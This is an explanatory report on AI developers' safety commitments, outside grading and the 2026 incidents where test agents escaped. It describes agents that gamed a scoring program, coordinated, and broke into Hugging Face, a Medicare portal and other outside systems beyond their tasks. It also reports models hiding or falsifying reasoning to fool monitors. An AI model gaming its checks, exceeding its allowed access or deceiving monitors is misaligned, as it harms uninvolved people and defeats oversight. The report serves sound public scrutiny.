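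Anthropic went further in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, it had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now describes that commitment as one it made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Version 3.0 replaced it with promises that depend on where rivals stand. They apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model:

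| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival is close and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

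The last row describes what critics of the race worry about most. The first row contains the revision's most quoted words, that Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the 2016 model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the leading team could be only as safe as its lead allowed, and Anthropic has now put much the same limit in writing. The second row resembles the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back if it is confident that the others will. The second row also requires good information about rivals' safeguards, which is another reason for outside audits.

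Anthropic says it loosened the promise because of a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it made the change in anticipation of needing it.

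A second reason has less to do with rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, describes a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to declare it. A promise that gives a company a reason to misjudge its own models may be worth less than a weaker promise with honest reporting. But a company could use this argument to excuse dropping almost any strict rule it applies to itself.

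Defenders also say that the old promise was never as firm as it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of the change by someone who had pushed for it, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers had not made similar ones. The writer accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause. If this account is right, the episode is better evidence that voluntary promises can do little to bind the companies that make them than that Anthropic suddenly lost its nerve.

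The revision also committed Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve that report. Anthropic also promised to maintain or improve its protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

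So the rewrite is good evidence that Anthropic expects competition to limit its precautions, but weaker evidence that it has relaxed any of them. Critics also hold the companies at least partly responsible for the race. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says they spent years stalling meaningful regulation. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic does write in Version 3.0 that third parties should ideally govern all frontier developers, so it is at least asking for the kind of constraint that would make its old promise easier to keep.

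### How outsiders grade the developers

The broadest comparison of developers' conduct is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey it sent them, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven independent experts then graded each company in the domains they knew, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

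| Company | Overall | Score | Previous edition | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
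| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for the extreme risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers considered even the best efforts to do this "entirely inadequate".

The reviewers' comments on the frameworks are more useful than the grades because they identify what is missing. xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds do not bind the company. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could stop a release against executives' wishes. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no framework. Leading developers pledged to write such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The large American companies have mostly done what they pledged, but the reviewers found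 little in their frameworks that would force a company to stop.

They also found that Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. One reviewer said these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

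The scores deserve some caution. The four companies that did not answer the survey have the four lowest scores. The institute admits that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice, so the scores may partly reflect how much companies disclosed. It also had to take companies' own accounts as true. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told AFP the method does not suit its approach of publishing open-weight models. That complaint is fair for some indicators, but it hardly explains why a company would have no full safety framework.

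The index also rewards certain policy positions. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another covers its stance on AI safety laws. A third is whether it answered the institute's survey. A developer that took excellent precautions but opposed regulation would lose marks. The panel includes the founder of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Small changes in grade also mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but missed a C+ by only 0.02 points.

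The index supports the third premise with informed opinion that every company's precautions are inadequate, and with specific gaps that anyone can check. It gives much less support to the fourth. All nine companies face competition, yet Anthropic scored eight times as high as Mistral, so something else must account for much of the difference. Leadership and local legal requirements are obvious candidates.

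### When rivals copy good practice

Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for rivals copying each other's good safety practices. Sometimes a company publishes a technique that others can use, but his main example is recruitment. He says he asks each recruit who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

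Safety frameworks fit this account. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, partly as an example for others, and a dozen companies had one by the end of 2025. But the companies were also preparing for regulation. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached. OpenAI has also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets requirements in California and the European Union. It is hard to say how many of these frameworks would exist if nobody had expected a law.

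Embedded evaluators are a clearer case, because no law required them. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to taking them on, and the company has since begun working with some. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. OpenAI was quick to follow Anthropic on a burdensome practice, although so far it has only promised to adopt it.

Companies can copy looser rules as easily as stricter ones. OpenAI made its safeguards partly conditional on what rivals do in April 2025, Anthropic did the same with its commitment to pause ten months later, and by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted four companies retreating from their commitments. This sequence does not prove that any of them imitated another. But if one company's example can lead others to tighten their rules, it can probably lead them to loosen their rules too. Amodei concedes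 that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### Models held back

Developers have also given up time or sales for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

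Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run and its new 14-day hold on using new models for research also belong on this list. The hold is a voluntary version of the speed limit that Amodei wants in law, but it lasts less than a quarter of the 60 days at the lower end of his proposal. It slows Anthropic's research if its models speed that research up as much as the company says, but two weeks is still a short time to find a subtle fault in a model.

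These decisions count against the strongest form of the third premise, that developers never let safety interfere with business. But a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. It could drive away OpenAI's customers and lead to lawsuits, so a company with no concern for the public might shelve it too. Holding back a model that customers would have paid for and that mainly threatened third parties is better evidence of concern for others, and Mythos comes closer to that description.

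### Competition or ordinary haste

Even a monopolist would have reasons to rush. Its investors want revenue, its engineers want to see their work released, and testing is slow and expensive.

The reasons that companies give for loosening a rule are one clue to whether rivals caused it. Four changes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies show how mixed those reasons are:

| Change | Reason the company gave | Rivals mentioned? |
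|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three (2024) | To avoid rushed, lower-quality testing | No |
| OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework (2025) | Other policies and investigations cover it | No |
| OpenAI may adjust its requirements (2025) | A rival might release a high-risk system with weaker safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic narrows its promise to pause (2026) | Stopping alone could make the world less safe | Yes |

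The second change drew criticism because, as Fortune (2025) reported, it made testing for a model's power to spread disinformation optional. The change may have been a mistake, but nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that competition caused it. However, companies have reasons to choose their explanations carefully. Blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that something was too expensive, but a company that wants to seem in control may prefer not to mention rivals at all.

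Shorter safety tests are just as ambiguous. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* refers to reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI says it changed its methods because it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It has built automated tests to keep up, and says that experts still carry out deeper checks. An automated test may do in an hour what once took a week, so the length of a review doesn't show whether it would catch a dangerous model. Even if the tests did get worse, the faster schedule could be due to competition or simply to better technology.

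It is more telling to compare what a company does when it is ahead with what it does when rivals are close. A company that hurries because of competition should slow down when it has a lead, while one that is merely impatient will hurry in both situations. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos fits the competition explanation, since the Future of Life Institute describes the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws as unprecedented, which suggests that Anthropic was ahead. Anthropic has also promised to behave this way in future. But one release is not enough to establish a pattern. A full test would need to compare many release dates with what each company knew about its rivals at the time, and companies keep most of that information private.

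A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon early in 2026 shows the effects of rivalry more directly. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its own models for use on classified networks. It says it has many of the same worries as Anthropic, though critics think its agreement still allows a wide range of military uses. Anthropic lost the business to a rival, which is what companies fear when they consider holding back alone. But Claude also rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so Anthropic's restraint seems to have won it some customers as well.

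### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Amodei writes that the accord also encourages steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

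These measures correspond to some of the gaps the Future of Life Institute found. An outside auditor could check claims that the institute had to take on trust. A board committee could stop a release that executives at Google DeepMind or OpenAI wanted, provided it had the authority and was willing to use it. For xAI, even basic internal controls tied to its own thresholds would be an improvement.

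The accord's main omission is a means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, a weakness it shares with the pledges that the companies have been revising. It also lacks the speed limit and the duty to publish audits that Gan found missing. Anthropic has promised to match its rivals' precautions only if it has strong evidence of what they are, and confidential audits would not provide that evidence. The accord also leaves out the Chinese developers and Mistral, so a signatory that wants to loosen its rules can still point to a competitor that has not signed.

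## The incidents of 2026 and how developers responded

In the summer before the White House Accord, models from four of its six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) went beyond the limits of security tests, and several broke into the computers of outside organisations. Most of these models were agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step.

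### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with more safeguards, and the other was a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that agents running these models got out of the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents ran their own code at 41 points in those systems, obtained login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

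Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the state of California says that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents also entered four accounts on other services, but that OpenAI said none of those intrusions was as serious.

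OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked.

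It was also unnecessary. The agents already had a way to produce passing answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the program would check how they had obtained the answers. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never added such a check.

People who fear a catastrophe and people who doubt one can both cite these findings. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they set out to cause damage. But hundreds of them attacked an uninvolved company to pass it, even though they noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks. One incident in which the agents had such a narrow aim is a poor basis for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

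OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. The technical report gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet during training. An internal team notices at about this time. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
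| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI takes it offline and adds restrictions. |
| 7 July | Security tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is responsible. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert about its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
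| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Whether OpenAI knew of the risk depends partly on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The staff who answered the June alert had already seen that agents were messaging one another. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp what this meant, and it accepts that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. But by 5 July, it knew that agents had taken over one of its own systems. Its decision to restart the tests two days later is probably the best evidence of recklessness in any of the 2026 cases.

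In OpenAI's defence, it had closed off the weaknesses it knew about before the agents escaped through one that nobody had discovered. It may have been thinking mainly of the danger to its own systems. If so, it never thought through the danger to outsiders, and "opaque recklessness" describes the decision better than plain recklessness does.

The outside investigation cannot settle what OpenAI's staff knew. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they flagged. They also acknowledge that in some judgment calls they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. The Decoder reports that METR said a full investigation,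 including into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In its technical report, however, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face to follow up an alert from its own monitoring tool. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court had ruled on Bonta's claims when he sued.

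OpenAI's precautions look inadequate for the risk. It had a good reason to switch off the filters that make a model refuse to hack, because the test measured how well the model could hack. It is less clear why it didn't use the monitoring it uses on its public products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, and a monitor that only raises an alarm need not affect a test score.

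Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Even if he is right, competition may not be the cause of that culture. OpenAI restarted the tests after two days, which could mean that it was in a hurry or that it believed it had fixed the problem. An investigator would need to know what deadlines the staff faced, and why, to tell which explanation is correct. No account of the incident can show what OpenAI would have done without competitors.

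### Misconfigured tests at other developers

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers have had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had placed a malicious software package in a public code library, and the package ran on 15 systems.

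Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked into an outside organisation's systems during a security test. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model unintended internet access. The Meta case and another at Google are both linked to Irregular, a contractor that tests the security risks of AI models.

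Based on what the companies have disclosed, negligence describes these cases better than recklessness. The companies knew their models might be able to hack, since they were testing for that. But a developer that believes it has cut a model off from the internet is not knowingly putting other people's computers at risk. That excuse is weaker after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, which gave every developer reason to check that its own tests were properly isolated.

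Several companies made the same kind of mistake, which makes OpenAI less unusual, but their precautions were still poor. Confirming that a test environment cannot reach the internet costs little compared with training a frontier model, and Anthropic's earliest faulty tests took place more than three months before it disclosed them.

The connection with Irregular suggests an explanation other than competition for at least two of the similar failures at four rival companies, because a fault in one contractor's methods could affect several customers. If that happened, the Meta and Google cases are not independent evidence about how careful each company is. Rivalry might have made the companies check the contractor's work less thoroughly, but misconfigured software is also common in industries where companies aren't racing each other.

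### The Australian portal and the delays in disclosure

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about this in September. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta alleges that agents reached foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. He appears to mean this case. If he is right, the people exposed were patients who had no part in developing or testing the model.

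The long delay looks bad, but it does not prove that OpenAI hid anything. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for other cases and said this would take months. It may have found the Australian access only during that search. If so, the main failure was in monitoring, and OpenAI could not have consciously disregarded this intrusion while it was happening. It would still be responsible for running agents that it could not adequately monitor, especially after staff noticed unauthorised internet access in May.

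The delays in the main cases vary widely:

| Case | Starting point | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet in training | Staff notice, around 26 May | Public, August | More than two months |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI finds the connection, 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; public, 21 July | A day or less |
| OpenAI agents access the Medicare portal | Access, June | Australian government, September | Two to four months |
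| An OpenAI agent escapes in training | Escape, 20 September | Public, 25 September | Five days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Earliest faulty tests, April | Public, 30 July | Three to four months |

The Medicare and Anthropic delays are counted from the events themselves, so they include any time before the developer noticed. Only a delay counted from discovery measures how willing a company was to disclose what happened.

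OpenAI responded fastest to the Hugging Face attack, but it would have struggled to keep that attack quiet. Hugging Face had already announced it and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI system. The May incident is a better test of candour, because no victim was likely to reveal it, and the public heard about it only after the Hugging Face attack.

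Developers have so far decided for themselves whether many incidents are serious enough to announce. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, admitted in September that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he said OpenAI was "not alone in this". A legal duty to report, with a deadline counted from when the developer discovers the incident, would fix this without limiting how fast anyone trains a model.

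### How often agents exceed their limits

Bonta says that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by 26 September. This number can't be compared directly with the number of incidents, because one incident can affect several organisations.

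Both figures are counts rather than rates. Eighty failures in a thousand test runs would be alarming, while 80 in a hundred million would suggest that the controls nearly always work. The counts also depend on how thoroughly a company searches. A developer that searches 50 petabytes of old data will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and may look more dangerous as a result.

Even for the Hugging Face attack, where some of the numbers are public, a failure rate would be misleading. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, so the 700 attackers were a small minority. But the agents recruited and directed one another, which makes the attack closer to a single failure with 700 participants than to 700 separate failures.

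Researchers can calculate a rate from an experiment because they know how many times they ran it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the test's conditions is plausibly between about 5 and 14 percent. The result applies to the models and tasks in that test, and the rate in ordinary use could be much higher or lower. The result also isn't evidence of recklessness, because a developer that allows such a test is helping to find the problem. Releasing the same model without responding to the result would be harder to defend.

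### The pauses and whether they have ended

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by shutting down the test. By 23 July, it had also shut down all known work involving that family of research models. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the research model and any models derived from it, and locked the model's parameters in restricted storage.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* then announced a broader pause on 18 August. For two weeks, the company halted reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety at the same time. OpenAI still released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

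On 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. OpenAI almost certainly knew of the risk by then, which makes this lapse harder to excuse than the one in May. But it stopped the affected run, announced a wider pause five days later and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, while California says five. OpenAI appears to count from 20 September and the state from the announcement. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier.

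OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, despite two months of repairs since July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and now bars internet access during training. This is evidence for pacing, because even a short pause gave the company time to find and repair serious weaknesses.

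Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A pause of that length would have ended well before December, but the announcement alone is not proof that all of the work has resumed.

Any halt leaves expensive computers and researchers partly idle, so these pauses, like the withheld models, show that developers sometimes give up speed for safety. But OpenAI also had its own business to protect, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The pauses were short, and even by OpenAI's count, the one in September lasted less than a fifth of the 60-day minimum wait in Amodei's proposal.

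Outsiders are getting more opportunity to check the fixes. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they will have access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, and that longer embedded assignments will follow.

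## What insiders and experts say, and how far to trust them

Employees of AI developers have the best view of unreleased models and of how their companies weigh safety against speed, while outside evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. In 2026 many employees have spoken publicly about the risks of their own work. But many also have a financial stake in their companies, and most of their colleagues probably share their assumptions. Their testimony is most reliable about what they have witnessed, and less so when they predict whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

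### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for the means to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta who signed, quotes the request for the "ability to deliberately pace the frontier of AI development" and says it needs much more clarity. Other comments indicate that the signatories wanted the American government to help create this ability, and that they were thinking mainly of AI systems that automate AI research.

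akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, which leaves only 18 from everywhere else. The list doesn't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign, so it cannot show what share of staff agreed.

Many signatories probably risked little by signing. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, so signatories from their companies were publicly agreeing with their bosses. Still, almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some expected trouble.

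Seventy people left public comments, and a few bear directly on the fourth premise, that competition causes much of the shortfall in precautions. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous, but says he has seen how it "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, feels that competition forces all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Grace Atwood of Anthropic says safety gets brief, well-intentioned attention before everyone returns to the race. None of them names a skipped test or a moved deadline. Their comments are a good reason to investigate, but outsiders can't check them without more detail.

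The signatories agree on less than one might expect from their number. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls building AI smarter than humans, without knowing how to control it, "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed so that someone would plan one properly. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, also wants the tools for a slowdown built before a crisis, and says the world may never need them. Dylan Moore of OpenAI does not want America to slow down while its competitors advance. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, warns that many slowdown proposals would concentrate control of AI.

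Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and wants much stronger restraint, quotes a comparison by Daniel Eth in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Eth likens a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that nobody can switch off. Someone who wants better chatbots and medicines soon can support pacing in this sense without contradicting themselves.

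### Resignations and unreleased models

Afisha Daily, a Russian outlet citing Axios, reported that at least ten people had left leading AI companies over safety fears by June 2025. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Jacob Coxon, who signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee, quit in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

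Giving up a job and shares is expensive, so a resignation is better evidence of sincere worry than a signature. But a handful of resignations can't show how common the worry is, because the news doesn't cover contented employees. They also don't establish which company is worst, since Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, which Coxon later left.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

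Mills gives two technical reasons for the concern. First, more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. Second, developers have tried to catch such cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account to satisfy the monitors. If so, one of the main ways of checking a model becomes less reliable as the model becomes more dangerous.

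The sources' anonymity protects them but makes their claims hard to weigh. Nobody counted the "many employees", and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The claim about false reasoning is more useful because an embedded evaluator could test it. The attack on Hugging Face also makes the general picture plausible, since agents running an unreleased model had already escaped from a test. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who wants the public to hear from these employees directly. A hearing would let lawmakers ask for dates and documents.

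Some insiders would keep the strongest models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports that reply, because one of the two models involved was never meant for release. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had argued in his comment on the July letter that if the rules cover only public models, the most advanced systems may move out of outsiders' sight and serve only a select few.

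### What the heads of the companies want

Amodei's first essay, in September, proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. The second, on 30 November, is closer to a draft law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

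1. Risk assessments: a developer would assess a new frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as before release. It would also report serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.
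3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer would have to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. A speed limit: after finishing a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work could continue throughout.
5. Pacing: an agency would set capability thresholds and could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei suggests no figures.

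According to ot.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most about six models a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The rule would hardly affect a developer that takes a year to build each model, but it would hold back one whose AI could produce a successor in weeks. The rule depends on what counts as "much more capable", though, and a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

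Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and those limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

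Altman and Brockman propose setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists some weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the measure is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman also do not say where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

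Hassabis of Google DeepMind had made a narrower proposal earlier in 2026. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* describes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees broker-dealers. Developers would submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* adds that industry would fund the body, that it could coordinate a slowdown if necessary, and that models from start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they reached the frontier.

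| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Public authorities, under a law | Developers, through shared standards | An industry-funded body with federal oversight |
| When checks apply | At training, internal use and release | Before each capability threshold | Up to 30 days before release |
| If a model fails | Authorities can block it | Not specified | No American release, once the tests are mandatory |

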